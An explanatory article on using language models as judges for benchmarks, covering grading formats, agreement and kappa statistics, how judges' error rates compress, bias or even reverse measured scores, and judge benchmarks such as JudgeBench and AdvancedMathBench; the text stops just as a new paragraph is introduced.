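# How language-model judges limit and distort measured AI progress

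## What does it mean for one language model to grade another?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI models and track progress from one release to the next. For many benchmarks, a second language model now grades the answers. It reads each question and answer and returns a score or a preference. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM is short for large language model). The model that grades is the *judge*, and the model whose answers it grades is the *candidate*. If GPT-4 scores a new chatbot's essays, GPT-4 is the judge and the chatbot is the candidate.

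Some benchmarks don't need a judge. A multiple-choice exam has an answer key, and a short program can compare the candidate's output with the key, character by character. But when Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) ran such a program on answers to exam questions for *JudgeBench*, they found that it marked some right answers wrong over small differences in format. They added a language model as a second check and discarded the answers on which the two checks disagreed.

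Open-ended tasks have no answer key. One benchmark question asks for a travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii, and two excellent posts may have hardly a phrase in common. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE measure how closely an output resembles a reference text, so a good post that differed from the reference would score poorly. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) called these metrics ineffective for such questions and thought it extremely hard to write a rule-based program that would do better.

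People can grade open-ended work, but slowly. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) had experts compare models' work with a human professional's on tasks such as reports and spreadsheets. A comparison took over an hour on average, and each model needed nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or about 2,000 expert hours if every comparison was a separate sitting. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked AI agents to replicate machine-learning papers from scratch. An expert could need tens of hours to grade a single attempt, while the automated judge graded one for about $66. Experts can also become unavailable. *EuroExec* (2026), a human-graded benchmark of executive decisions, becomes steadily harder to extend to newer models because its makers lose access to the experts who graded the first ones.

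### From a blog post to a standard method

In March 2023, a group of university researchers called LMSYS released a chatbot, Vicuna, and wanted a quick estimate of its quality. They used GPT-4 to help write 80 questions, collected answers from five chatbots, and asked GPT-4 to rate the answers out of 10. Vicuna's total score was 92% of ChatGPT's. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the post reporting these results, called the exercise "fun and non-scientific" and the method "not yet a rigorous approach".

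Three months later Zheng and colleagues, an overlapping group, published the first systematic study of the method. Others had tried similar things in the same months, but the practice grew out of this paper. It introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories from writing to mathematics, each with a follow-up question. Six models, including GPT-4, answered them. The researchers then paid 58 people, mostly graduate students, $20 for every 20 questions to compare pairs of answers, and checked GPT-4's judgments against the resulting votes, about 3,000 in all.

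### A grading call, from prompt to verdict

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) writes the operation as a function,

$$\hat{y} = J(x, C),$$

where $x$ is the thing under evaluation, $C$ is whatever context comes with it (the question, the instructions, perhaps a model solution) and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. In practice the function is a single request to a language model.

MT-Bench's standard prompt for comparing two answers begins with instructions for the judge to be impartial, to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore the order, length and authorship of the answers. The user's question follows, and then the two answers under the neutral names "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". The judge writes a short explanation and ends with one letter in double square brackets, either A, B, or C for a tie. A script finds the letter and records it.

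The script then sends the request again with the answers in the opposite order, because the order can change the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers, both from the same model, it gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. They therefore counted a win only if the same answer won both times, and treated inconsistent verdicts as a tie.

In one of their examples, GPT-4 judged two answers to a math problem about the total price of five novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. The correct total is $280, but Assistant A answered $115 and Assistant B answered $295. GPT-4 correctly calculated the subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, then added them up to $295 and declared B the winner. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the same problem without the assistants' answers, it got $280.

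The *ground truth* for an answer is the score it deserves, as determined by an exact check or careful experts. Here the ground truth is that both answers are wrong. GPT-4 could do the arithmetic needed to see this, but seeing the wrong answer apparently misled it.

### Three forms of grading

The simplest form is *single-answer grading*, in which the judge scores one answer at a time. On MT-Bench, each score runs from 1 to 10, and the benchmark score is the average over all 160 turns. Adding a new candidate takes little work, because the judge has to grade only that candidate's answers. But the judge may miss a subtle difference between two answers, and Zheng and colleagues expected a change of judge to shift absolute scores more than comparisons.

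In a *pairwise comparison*, as in the bookshop example, the judge picks the better of two answers. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 15 for six models to 435 for thirty. Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard avoid this by comparing every candidate with one fixed opponent, the *baseline model*, so thirty candidates need thirty sets of comparisons. The baseline is often an older version of GPT-4.

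The result is a *win rate*, the share of comparisons with the baseline model that the candidate wins, with a tie usually counting as half a win. A candidate that wins six of ten comparisons, loses three and ties one has a win rate of 65%. Not all published figures count ties this way. GDPval, where the baseline is a human professional, reports that 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work was better than or as good as the human's, which counts ties as full wins.

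In the third form, the judge also receives a *reference answer*, a solution supplied to it as correct, and checks the candidate against it. If the bookshop prompt had included the figure $280, GPT-4 would have had a figure other than $295 to work from. In a test on ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one. GPT-4 had written those references before it saw the candidates' answers.

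A rubric is similar to a reference answer, but it lists separate criteria that a good answer should meet. OpenAI's medical benchmark HealthBench uses rubrics. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors helped write its 5,000 scenarios, which have some 48,000 criteria, and GPT-4.1 scores the answers.

The forms can be combined. A judge can compare two answers with a reference beside them, or score a single answer against a rubric.

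### How well a judge matches people

*Agreement* is the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. If a judge and an expert each mark 100 answers right or wrong and their marks match on 84, agreement is 84%.

That sounds better than it may be. Suppose that both graders mark 80 of the 100 answers right. Two people handing out "right" at that rate without reading anything would still coincide on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the answers. *Cohen's kappa* takes this out:

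$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, which is halfway between chance agreement (0) and perfect agreement (1).

Using one language model to grade another became respectable because of an agreement rate measured on MT-Bench. GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. The MT-Bench paper gives several reasons to be cautious about concluding from this that GPT-4 was as good a grader as a person, or slightly better.

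The 85% agreement figure excludes ties. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with humans 66% of the time, and humans agreed with each other 63% of the time. If all verdicts are equally common, chance agreement is 50% with two verdicts and about 33% with three, so kappa, which corrects for chance, falls from 0.70 to roughly 0.49. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on MT-Bench's human-labelled comparisons and similarly found a kappa of about 0.48 for a judge with 85% agreement. Their agreement figure also excludes comparisons that the humans called ties, so ties probably account for much of the difference between 0.70 and 0.48.

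The comparison with 81% also favours the judge, as Zheng and colleagues explain in an appendix. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs agrees, so human agreement is a third, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. Any grader that tends to side with the majority will therefore beat the human figure without grading better than the humans. The fair upper limit is how often an individual agrees with the majority, which was 90%, and GPT-4 fell below that.

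Finally, agreement depended on how much the two models differed in quality. It was close to 100% when one model was far better than the other and only about 70% when the two were close. Early chatbots often differed widely, but a benchmark for the best current models mostly has to distinguish between models that are close in quality.

### The judge stays put while the candidates improve

When LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) published the first MT-Bench table, GPT-4 led it with 8.99 out of 10 and the next model had 7.94. The judge was marking the work of models weaker than itself. (It was also marking its own work, which is a separate difficulty.)

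The judge could not stay ahead of the candidates for long. A benchmark's makers choose a judge when they release it, normally one of the best models they can get, and then have a strong reason to keep it. Scores from different judges are not on the same scale, so if the makers change the judge, they must either re-mark every old candidate or give up comparing new results with old ones. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) points out that most such benchmarks build one particular commercial model into their code. Meanwhile new candidates arrive every few months, and after a year or two the judge is marking answers from models that are better than it is. Often it stays in use until its developer withdraws it, as has happened to GPT-4o.

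HealthBench's judge, GPT-4.1, came out in April 2025 and was still in use in October 2026. That month *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the medical information in Google's AI Overviews, used it to check answers against 41,180 criteria, one request per criterion, with HealthBench's original prompt and settings. The study first compared the judge with 6,200 grades by physicians and found agreement of 0.707, against the 0.709 that HealthBench had reported on the same measure. This is good evidence that the judge had not changed. But the comparison used model responses that HealthBench's makers had collected for that purpose, so it is little evidence of how well GPT-4.1 grades answers from stronger, later models.

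A judge's age seems to matter. On JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is right and the other subtly wrong, Norman and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 matched the ground truth 75% of the time, while the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) did so 96% of the time. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that judges from late 2024 could not reliably estimate the abilities of the first reasoning models of early 2025, which work through a problem at length before answering.

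Starace and colleagues were more hopeful about the same situation. They expected automated judges to improve and make PaperBench's scores more reliable. This is reasonable, but better judges only help if people switch to them, and then the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones.

### Is judging easier than answering?

Few people worried about this at the start, partly because of cost and convenience. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) identifies four assumptions in the literature: that model judges can stand in for people, that they are capable evaluators, that they scale, and that they are cheap. The second matters most here. A familiar argument for it is that checking a piece of work is usually easier than producing it, so a judge does not have to be as good as the candidate.

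Ordinary experience and some benchmarks support the argument that checking work is easier than doing it. GDPval's tasks take a professional seven hours on average, while each comparison took the graders over an hour on average. Replicating a PaperBench paper takes an expert at least several days. Starace and colleagues split each replication into small requirements that a judge can check without replicating the paper. They estimate that an expert who knew the paper could check any one of them in under 15 minutes.

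Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench on nearly the opposite idea, that a model that cannot reliably answer a question will also have trouble telling its own right answers from its wrong ones. They collected questions that GPT-4o got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and paired a right answer with a wrong one for each question. When GPT-4o judged these pairs, it did only slightly better than guessing.

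If checking an answer is much easier than producing one, GPT-4.1 can keep reliably grading models that are more capable than it is, perhaps for years. But if Tan and colleagues are right, its verdicts get worse on exactly the questions where newer models outperform it.

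## How do a judge's mistakes limit the scores it can report?

In the simplest case, a judge marks every answer either right or wrong. The share of right answers that it accepts is its *true positive rate*, $p$, and the share of wrong answers that it rejects is its *true negative rate*, $q$. For example, a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones has $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.8$.

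Now give this judge 1,000 answers from a candidate whose *true score*, $b$, is 80%, meaning that 800 of the answers really are right. The judge accepts 720 of those 800. It also accepts 40 of the 200 wrong answers by mistake, so it reports 760 out of 1,000, or 76%. The same count works for any candidate:

$$\text{measured score} = p\,b + (1-q)(1-b)$$

The term $p\,b$ is the right answers that the judge accepts, and $(1-q)(1-b)$ is the wrong answers that get past it.

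Medical statisticians faced the same problem earlier with screening tests, which miss some sick people and flag some healthy ones, so the share of positive tests differs from the share of people who are ill. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls the formula the "classical misclassification relationship", and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) credits the standard correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. The formula also covers pairwise comparisons if "right" means that the candidate's answer is better than its opponent's, and $b$ is then the true win rate. Scores from 1 to 10 need more than two error rates, but the reasoning is similar.

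### Ceiling, slope and crossover

Collecting the terms in $b$ gives

$$\text{measured score} = (1-q) + (p+q-1)\,b$$

If $p$ and $q$ are the same for every candidate, this is a straight line. It starts at $1-q$, the score of a candidate with no right answers, and ends at $p$, the score of a perfect candidate. So $p$ is the *ceiling*. With the judge above, every model that never makes a mistake scores 90%.

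The slope of the line is $p+q-1$, here 0.7, so a true gain of ten points raises the reported score by seven. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, call this slope the Youden index, a name from medical testing. The index is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that can't tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, a judge that accepts everything has $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, so its index is 0 and it gives every candidate 100%.

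Four candidates with true scores of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% would get 48%, 62%, 76% and 86.5% from our judge. The range shrinks from 55 points to 38.5, which is the mildest form of *score compression*, but the order stays the same. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) makes the same point about comparing two versions of a product: if the judge is equally accurate on both, the measured difference is the true difference times $p+q-1$, so its sign is correct as long as $p+q-1$ is positive.

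Even so, compression makes models with similar scores harder to tell apart. This judge would report 85.1% and 86.5% for models with true scores of 93% and 95%. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.4, while the random variation between samples of questions grows, because it is larger for scores closer to 50%. If each model answers its own random sample, telling these two apart takes about 4.4 times as many questions with this judge as with an exact check.

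Our judge adds 8 points to the candidate at 40% and takes 8.5 off the one at 95%. This difference between the measured and the true score is the *judge bias*:

$$\text{judge bias} = (1-q)(1-b) - (1-p)\,b$$

It is zero when the judge wrongly accepts exactly as many answers as it wrongly rejects, which happens at

$$b = \frac{1-q}{(1-p)+(1-q)}$$

For our judge this crossover point is 0.2/0.3, or two thirds. If 200 of 300 answers are right, the judge rejects 20 of the right answers and accepts 20 of the 100 wrong ones, so it still reports 200 as right. It overstates the score of a candidate whose true accuracy is below two thirds and understates the score of one above it. Lee and colleagues' example is a slightly more lenient judge, with $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.7$, whose crossover is at 75%.

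The crossover depends only on the ratio between the rates of the two kinds of mistake. A judge with $p = 0.99$ and $q = 0.8$ overstates every candidate up to a true score of about 95%. If the two rates are swapped, the judge understates every candidate above about 5%, even though the slope is the same. A judge that rejects right answers much less often than it accepts wrong ones therefore overstates all but the very best models, including many strong ones.

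A judge's score can also look accurate by luck, when the true accuracy happens to be near the judge's crossover point, where its two kinds of error cancel out. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on questions about perovskite solar cells. A frontier model given relevant passages but no answer key reported an overall accuracy of 20.8%, when the true figure was 20.4%. Yet it had rejected 33.2% of the right answers and accepted 8.9% of the wrong ones. Those error rates put the crossover at 21%, very close to the candidates' true accuracy. If a better system got 60% of the questions right and the error rates held, the same judge would report about 44%.

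### When the error rates change with the candidate

The straight line depends on Lee and colleagues' assumption that a judge's error rates stay the same from one set of answers to the next. If the rates change, the formula still holds for each candidate separately, but each candidate has its own $p$ and $q$. The ceiling is then the value of $p$ for a perfect candidate, which testing the judge on older models' answers won't reveal.

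$p$ is likely to fall as candidates improve, because it is an average over a candidate's right answers, and a strong candidate's right answers include ones to hard questions that a weak candidate gets wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, cites a judge without reference answers that rejected 0.6% of right answers on the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% on the hardest quarter. At those rates, $p$ would be 99.4% for a candidate that solves only the easiest quarter and about 75% for one that solves only the easiest and hardest quarters, even if the judge treated both candidates the same on every question.

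Comparing candidates on the same problems removes this effect. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured $p$ only on problems that every candidate had solved at least once, and found that it rose slightly with the candidate's strength. But $q$ fell steeply, in one case from 0.68 on a weak model's answers to 0.17 on a strong model's.

The table below applies made-up error rates of this kind to the same four candidates. In the column "$p$ falls", $p$ takes the values 0.92, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.80 while $q$ stays at 0.8. In the column "$q$ falls", $p$ stays at 0.9 while $q$ is 0.85, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30. The last column combines the two.

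| True score | Constant rates | $p$ falls | $q$ falls | Both fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 48.0% | 48.8% | 45.0% | 45.8% |
| 60% | 62.0% | 62.0% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| 80% | 76.0% | 72.8% | 80.0% | 76.8% |
| 95% | 86.5% | 77.0% | 89.0% | 79.5% |

A falling $p$ distorts scores most for the strongest candidates. A 15-point rise in true accuracy, from 80% to 95%, raises the reported score by 10.5 points if the judge's rates stay constant, but by only 4.2 points if $p$ falls. If $p$ fell slightly further for the best candidate, to 0.75 instead of 0.80, that candidate would score 72.3%, just below a model that gets four times as many questions wrong.

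When $q$ falls, the judge accepts more wrong answers and scores rise. This has little effect on a candidate that answers 95% of questions correctly, because it gives few wrong answers. If $q$ drops by ten points, a candidate at 40% gains six points and a candidate at 95% gains half a point. Even if the judge accepted every wrong answer, the candidate at 95% would score only 90.5% with $p$ at 0.9. A drop in $p$ affects the stronger candidate more. If $p$ drops by ten points, the candidate at 40% loses four points and the candidate at 95% loses nine and a half.

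Near the top, the two changes partly cancel out in the level of the scores, but not in the gap between candidates. The extra leniency helps the candidate at 80% more than the one at 95%, because the weaker candidate gives more wrong answers. When both rates fall, the 15-point gap between them shrinks to 2.7 points in the judge's scores.

When two models have similar true scores, a small difference in the judge's error rates between them can reverse their order. Schultzberg gives an example in which a new version of a system raises the true score from 63% to 65%. The judge has $p = 0.90$ and $q = 0.95$ for the old version, but its $p$ is three points lower for the new one. The judge's reported score therefore falls by a quarter of a point, even though the true score rose by two. A larger set of questions doesn't help, because it only makes the wrong estimate more precise. With the judge from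 our running example, a drop of about 1.5 points in $p$ would hide an improvement from 93% to 95%.

A judge ranks the weaker of two candidates higher exactly when its bias favours that candidate by more than the difference in their true scores. Ameur and colleagues prove that the same condition applies to scores corrected with one pair of error rates for all candidates. They also cite an analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest runs but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Length may not be the cause, as they note, but agents that take more steps to succeed would still be at a disadvantage.

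### A judge that ranks models backwards

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) describes a case in which a fairly accurate judge ranks the candidates in exactly the reverse of their true order.

Their Proposition 1 is about questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no. The judge answers each question itself and accepts a candidate's answer if it matches its own. Every candidate is right wherever the judge is right, and on some further questions as well. Suppose there are 100 questions and the judge gets 80 of them right:

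| Candidate | Both right | Only the candidate right | Both wrong | True score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80% | 100% |
| B | 80 | 5 | 15 | 85% | 95% |
| C | 80 | 10 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| D | 80 | 15 | 5 | 95% | 85% |
| E | 80 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 80% |

The judge accepts the answers under "both right" and "both wrong". Each question has only two options, so a candidate that is wrong where the judge is wrong has given the same wrong answer, and the judge marks it right. A candidate that answers one of these questions correctly disagrees with the judge and loses a mark. Candidate A gets full marks because it gives the same answers as the judge, and Candidate E comes last even though all its answers are correct.

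Write $x$ for the judge's own accuracy, here 0.8. The measured score is then

$$x + (1-b)$$

which falls by one point for every point of true improvement. In terms of the earlier formula, $q$ is 0 for every candidate that makes mistakes, because the judge shares all of those mistakes. And $p$ is $x/b$, which falls from 1 for candidate A to 0.8 for candidate E. The proposition is thus an extreme case of falling $p$, joined to a judge that never catches a wrong answer.

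It needs three assumptions, and real judges break all of them to some degree.

One assumption is that each question has only two possible answers. With four options, the judge and the candidate can choose different wrong answers, and the judge then correctly rejects the candidate's. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. If the judge and the candidate give the same answer on a share $c$ of the questions they both get wrong, the measured score becomes $x + c(1-b)$. At $c = 0.6$, candidates A to E would score 92%, 89%, 86%, 83% and 80%. The ranking is still backwards, but the gaps are smaller. Even if $c$ were 0, so that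 the judge never accepted a wrong answer, every candidate would score 80%, and the better candidates' improvement still wouldn't show.

Proposition 1 also assumes that candidates are right wherever the judge is. Dorner and colleagues defend this as an approximation, citing Mania and Sra's earlier finding that a better classifier tends to be better on nearly every individual example. But real models do miss some questions that a weaker judge gets right, and a candidate's score rises by a full mark for each of these that it newly answers correctly. Each new right answer on a question that the judge gets wrong lowers the score by 0.6 of a mark on average, again taking $c = 0.6$, because that was the chance that the old wrong answer matched the judge's. The two effects balance when 37.5% of the new right answers are on questions that the judge gets right.

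This explains how a judge can work well for years and then fail. Weak models improve mostly on questions that the judge can answer, so their scores rise as they should. A model that already gets nearly all of those questions right can only improve on the rest, where improving lowers its score.

The remaining assumption is that the judge only compares the candidate's answer with its own. Judges usually also read the candidate's reasoning, which may change their verdict for better or worse. But Zhou and colleagues found that judges tend to work out their own solution first, and that on hard problems 39.1% of wrongful rejections involved a mistake in that solution. So real judges behave partly like the judge in Proposition 1. The resemblance probably varies with the task, and should be weakest where a candidate's reasoning is easy to check.

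Kim and colleagues took the most accurate model from each developer and graded all the other models against its answers. Each judge tended to overstate the accuracy of models less accurate than itself and to understate the accuracy of models more accurate than itself.

Dorner and colleagues tried the same thing with rankings on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. They replaced the answer key with the answers of GPT-4, which is right on 84% of the questions. The candidates included Claude Sonnet and two fictitious models, which they made by correcting some of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers until its accuracy rose by 5% and 10%. The ranking under GPT-4's key differed greatly from the true one. This key would necessarily rank GPT-4 above a perfect model, because GPT-4 would score 100% against its own answers and the perfect model would score 84%.

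Fictitious models may make the problem look worse than it is, so a second test used the ten best real models on the exam as of July 2024. The judge was Llama 3 70B, with 79% accuracy. The resulting ranking was still far from the true one, though not fully reversed. Llama 3 70B was also one of the ten candidates, and it was bound to come first because the test scored candidates against its answers. A partial reversal is to be expected, since real candidates miss some questions that the judge gets right.

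The problem was less the judge's accuracy than the errors it shared with the candidates. In an appendix, Dorner and colleagues used a key that was right on only 60% of the questions and gave a random wrong option on the others, and it preserved both rankings almost perfectly. Such a judge has $p = 0.6$, and it matches any particular wrong answer with probability 0.4/3, so $q$ is about 0.87. The slope is 0.47, and a perfect candidate would score only 60%. But because the errors don't depend on which model is answering, $p$ and $q$ are the same for every model, and the reported score is again a straight-line function of true accuracy. With enough questions, an inaccurate judge with random errors ranks models better than an accurate judge whose errors the candidates share.

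### What an agreement rate allows

Proposition 2 shows how little a judge's rate of agreement with ground truth guarantees, though people usually defend a judge by citing that rate. GPT-4, for example, reached 85% agreement with human voters on MT-Bench. The judge in the table above agrees with the truth on 80 of 100 answers for each of the five candidates, but ranks the candidates in reverse order.

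If agreement is 85%, then 15% of the judge's verdicts are wrong. Each wrongly accepted answer adds one to the candidate's count, and each wrongly rejected answer subtracts one. The measured score is therefore 15 points too high if all the wrong verdicts are acceptances, and 15 points too low if they are all rejections. More generally, by the proposition, the judge bias at agreement rate $r$ can be as high as $1-r$ if the candidate has enough wrong answers for the judge to accept ($b \le r$), and as low as $-(1-r)$ if it has enough right answers for the judge to reject ($b \ge 1-r$).

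If two candidates both have a true score of 70% and the judge is right about 85% of each one's answers, it could still score one at 85% and the other at 55%. Agreement alone guarantees the correct order only when the true scores differ by more than $2(1-r)$, where $r$ is the agreement rate, or 30 points here. Dorner and colleagues note that the best models often differ by only a few points. To guarantee the order of two models that are two points apart, agreement would have to exceed 99% for each.

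Proposition 2 assumes almost nothing about the judge, and it describes the worst case. Actual judges usually make both kinds of mistake, which partly cancel. In the solar-cell study, the error rates imply agreement of about 86%, so the bias could have been up to 14 points in either direction, but it was 0.4. Proposition 2 is a good reason not to accept an agreement rate as proof that a ranking is right, but it is not evidence that published scores are 15 points off. Proposition 1 gives more reason to worry about published scores, because its judge reaches both limits, with a bias of +20 points for candidate A and −20 for candidate E, through shared mistakes of a kind that real models make.

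When a candidate is very strong, the judge's mistakes must lower its score on balance. Suppose again that agreement is 85%, and that the candidate's true score is 95%. The judge makes 15 wrong verdicts per 100 answers, but it can wrongly accept at most 5, because only 5 answers are wrong. It must wrongly reject at least 10, so it reports a score of at most 90%. More generally, a judge always understates a candidate's score if the candidate makes fewer than half as many mistakes as the judge makes in grading it. This holds for any pass-or-fail judge, whatever the source of its errors. But the agreement rate must be measured on that candidate's own answers, and published rates often come from older models' answers, as HealthBench's does.

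## Which errors in strong answers do judges miss?

Judges accept a larger share of wrong answers from strong models than from weak ones, and Zhou and colleagues looked into why. Weak models often contradict themselves or get basic arithmetic wrong, and a judge can reject such an answer without knowing the solution. Strong models make these errors less often. A typical wrong answer from a strong model misses a case early on, then reasons consistently from there to a well-organised conclusion, so nothing after the mistake looks odd.

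Harder problems did not consistently make judges accept more wrong answers, although they do make judges reject more right ones.

### A proof with one bad step

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, print a language model's proof that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area. Shortened, and with the routine steps filled in, the argument runs like this:

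1. Let a point $(x(t), y(t))$ travel once around the curve as $t$ goes from 0 to $2\pi$. The perimeter is $L = \int_0^{2\pi}\sqrt{x'^2+y'^2}\,dt$ and the enclosed area is $A = \tfrac12\int_0^{2\pi}(xy'-yx')\,dt$.
2. The curve with the smallest $L$ for a fixed area $A_0$ must be a stationary point of $L+\lambda(A-A_0)$ for some constant $\lambda$. In other words, tiny changes to the curve leave this quantity unchanged to first order.
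3. Working out this condition shows that the curve has the same curvature at every point.
4. A simple closed curve with constant curvature is a circle.
5. A circle of area $A_0$ exists and has perimeter $2\sqrt{\pi A_0}$. This is therefore the smallest possible perimeter, and $L^2 \ge 4\pi A$ for every such curve.

The theorem is true, and the expert who graded the proof found only a minor sign slip in the curvature calculation. The fatal error is in step 5. Steps 2 to 4 show that *if* a shortest curve exists, it is a circle, but they don't show that one exists. The same kind of argument would prove that 1 is the largest whole number. Any whole number $n$ above 1 is smaller than $n^2$, so it can't be the largest, which leaves only 1.

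A judge that checks each line against known results will find few errors, and recognizing the theorem makes it more likely to accept the proof, because the conclusion is correct. To reject the proof for the right reason, the judge has to identify what step 5 requires and notice that no earlier step establishes it. If it instead rejected the proof by wrongly treating the sign slip as fatal, a pass-or-fail record would still count the verdict as correct.

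### JudgeBench

Each of JudgeBench's 350 pairs contains one correct and one subtly wrong answer, both written by GPT-4o. Tan and colleagues took 154 pairs from college-level exam questions, 98 from reasoning puzzles, 56 from competition mathematics and 42 from programming contests. Using one model for both answers keeps their style similar, and any bias a judge has towards its own writing should not favour either answer.

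One question asks how many bits a noisy channel can carry if its *output* power is limited to 2 and the noise has power 1. The formula is $\tfrac12\log_2(1+S/N)$, where $S$ is signal power and $N$ is noise power. The output contains both, so $S$ is 2 − 1 = 1 and the capacity is 0.5 bits. The wrong answer uses $S = 2$ and gets 0.79 bits. Both answers look competent, and the judge has to notice that the limit of 2 includes the noise.

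Each judge saw every pair in both orders and got no credit for a pair if its two verdicts conflicted. A judge that guessed at random each time would score 25%, and one that guessed once per pair and kept its answer would score 50%. GPT-4o scored 51% with a basic prompt and 57% with one that had it write its own answer first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64%. Eight of the ten models fine-tuned for grading scored about 40% or less. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini had the best score in the paper, 81%.

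Those scores are now out of date. In September 2026, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, reported 93.1% for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. They scored each pair in one order only, which is easier, but GPT-6 Astra's verdicts changed the least of any judge's when they reversed the order. Scores also depend on the settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 87.4% in this test, where it had to answer with little reasoning and no written explanation, compared with the 96% that Norman and colleagues found.

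GPT-6 Astra's score of 93% shows that it catches most errors that GPT-4o, a much weaker model, made in 2024. But the score is weaker evidence of how well it would catch errors by models of its own generation. Tan and colleagues saw an early sign of this difference when they built 270 more pairs from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest general-purpose judge in their tests. All five judges they compared did worse on the new pairs. GPT-4o dropped from 57% to 54%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now judging its own answers, dropped from 64% to 45%.

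A judge that catches random errors very well can still miss the errors a particular model tends to make, so *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) calls for testing a judge on errors from the model it will grade.

### When the candidates agree, and when they don't

In ordinary use, unlike in JudgeBench, both answers may be right or both wrong. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) included these cases when it tested judges, using eight openly available models and three sets of mathematics problems. The judge read two worked solutions and decided whether both were right, neither was, or only the first or only the second was.

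The best judge overall was Llama 3.1 70B. Its accuracy depended heavily on whether the two candidates had reached the same final answer:

| Problems | Same answer | Different answers | Exactly one right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | 95% | 70% | 78% |
| Multiple-choice problems (AQUA-RAT) | 80% | 57% | 66% |
| Competition problems (MATH) | 79% | 49% | 72% |

When two candidates agree, both are often right, and the four largest judges recognised over 95% of the cases where both were right. They did worst on pairs in which both answers were wrong. Easy pairs can therefore make a judge's average accuracy look good, even though only pairs where two models' answers differ help to tell the models apart.

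When exactly one answer was right, the judges largely favored the generally stronger model's answer, whether or not it was correct. Their accuracy sometimes approached 100% when the stronger model was right, but was often below 20% when the weaker model was right.

Stephan and colleagues suspect that stronger models write more convincingly. As evidence, they predicted 70% to 75% of the verdicts from surface features of the text, such as sequences of nouns and verbs, without looking at the mathematics. But style may not be the whole explanation, because the judge may well get the same questions wrong that a strong model gets wrong and a weak one gets right.

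This type of mistake helps the stronger model, so it widens the measured gap between the two models. The judges reliably identified which model was better overall, but they were much less useful for deciding which of two particular answers to believe.

Newer judges are harder to mislead with style. Li and colleagues tested judges on pairs of right and wrong answers, with each answer written in a plainer and a more elaborate version. GPT-6 Astra was 91.8% accurate when both answers had the same style and 90.1% accurate when the wrong one was more elaborate. The drop was larger, from 85.4% to 76.6%, for JEV, a cheap commercial judge that gives a verdict with probabilities but no written reasoning.

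### Proofs graded by experts

The proof about the circle comes from the part of AdvancedMathBench that tests judges, which contains 888 proofs that language models wrote for university-level problems. Model-written proofs often contain a harmless slip before the mistake that invalidates them, so experts with doctoral-level training read each proof to the end. They recorded the first fatal error and any smaller, repairable errors before it.

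The headline result is a best "balanced F1" of 65.1, by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the true positive rate $p$ and the true negative rate $q$:

$$\text{balanced F1} = \frac{2pq}{p+q}$$

The score is low if either rate is low, so a judge that accepts everything gets zero. The 65.1 also reflects the judge's reasons for rejecting faulty proofs. Another model compared those reasons with the expert's comments and gave only partial credit if they didn't fully match. A judge that missed the fatal error and objected to something else got half credit.

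A benchmark that records only pass or fail needs just the verdict, and on that measure the scores are higher:

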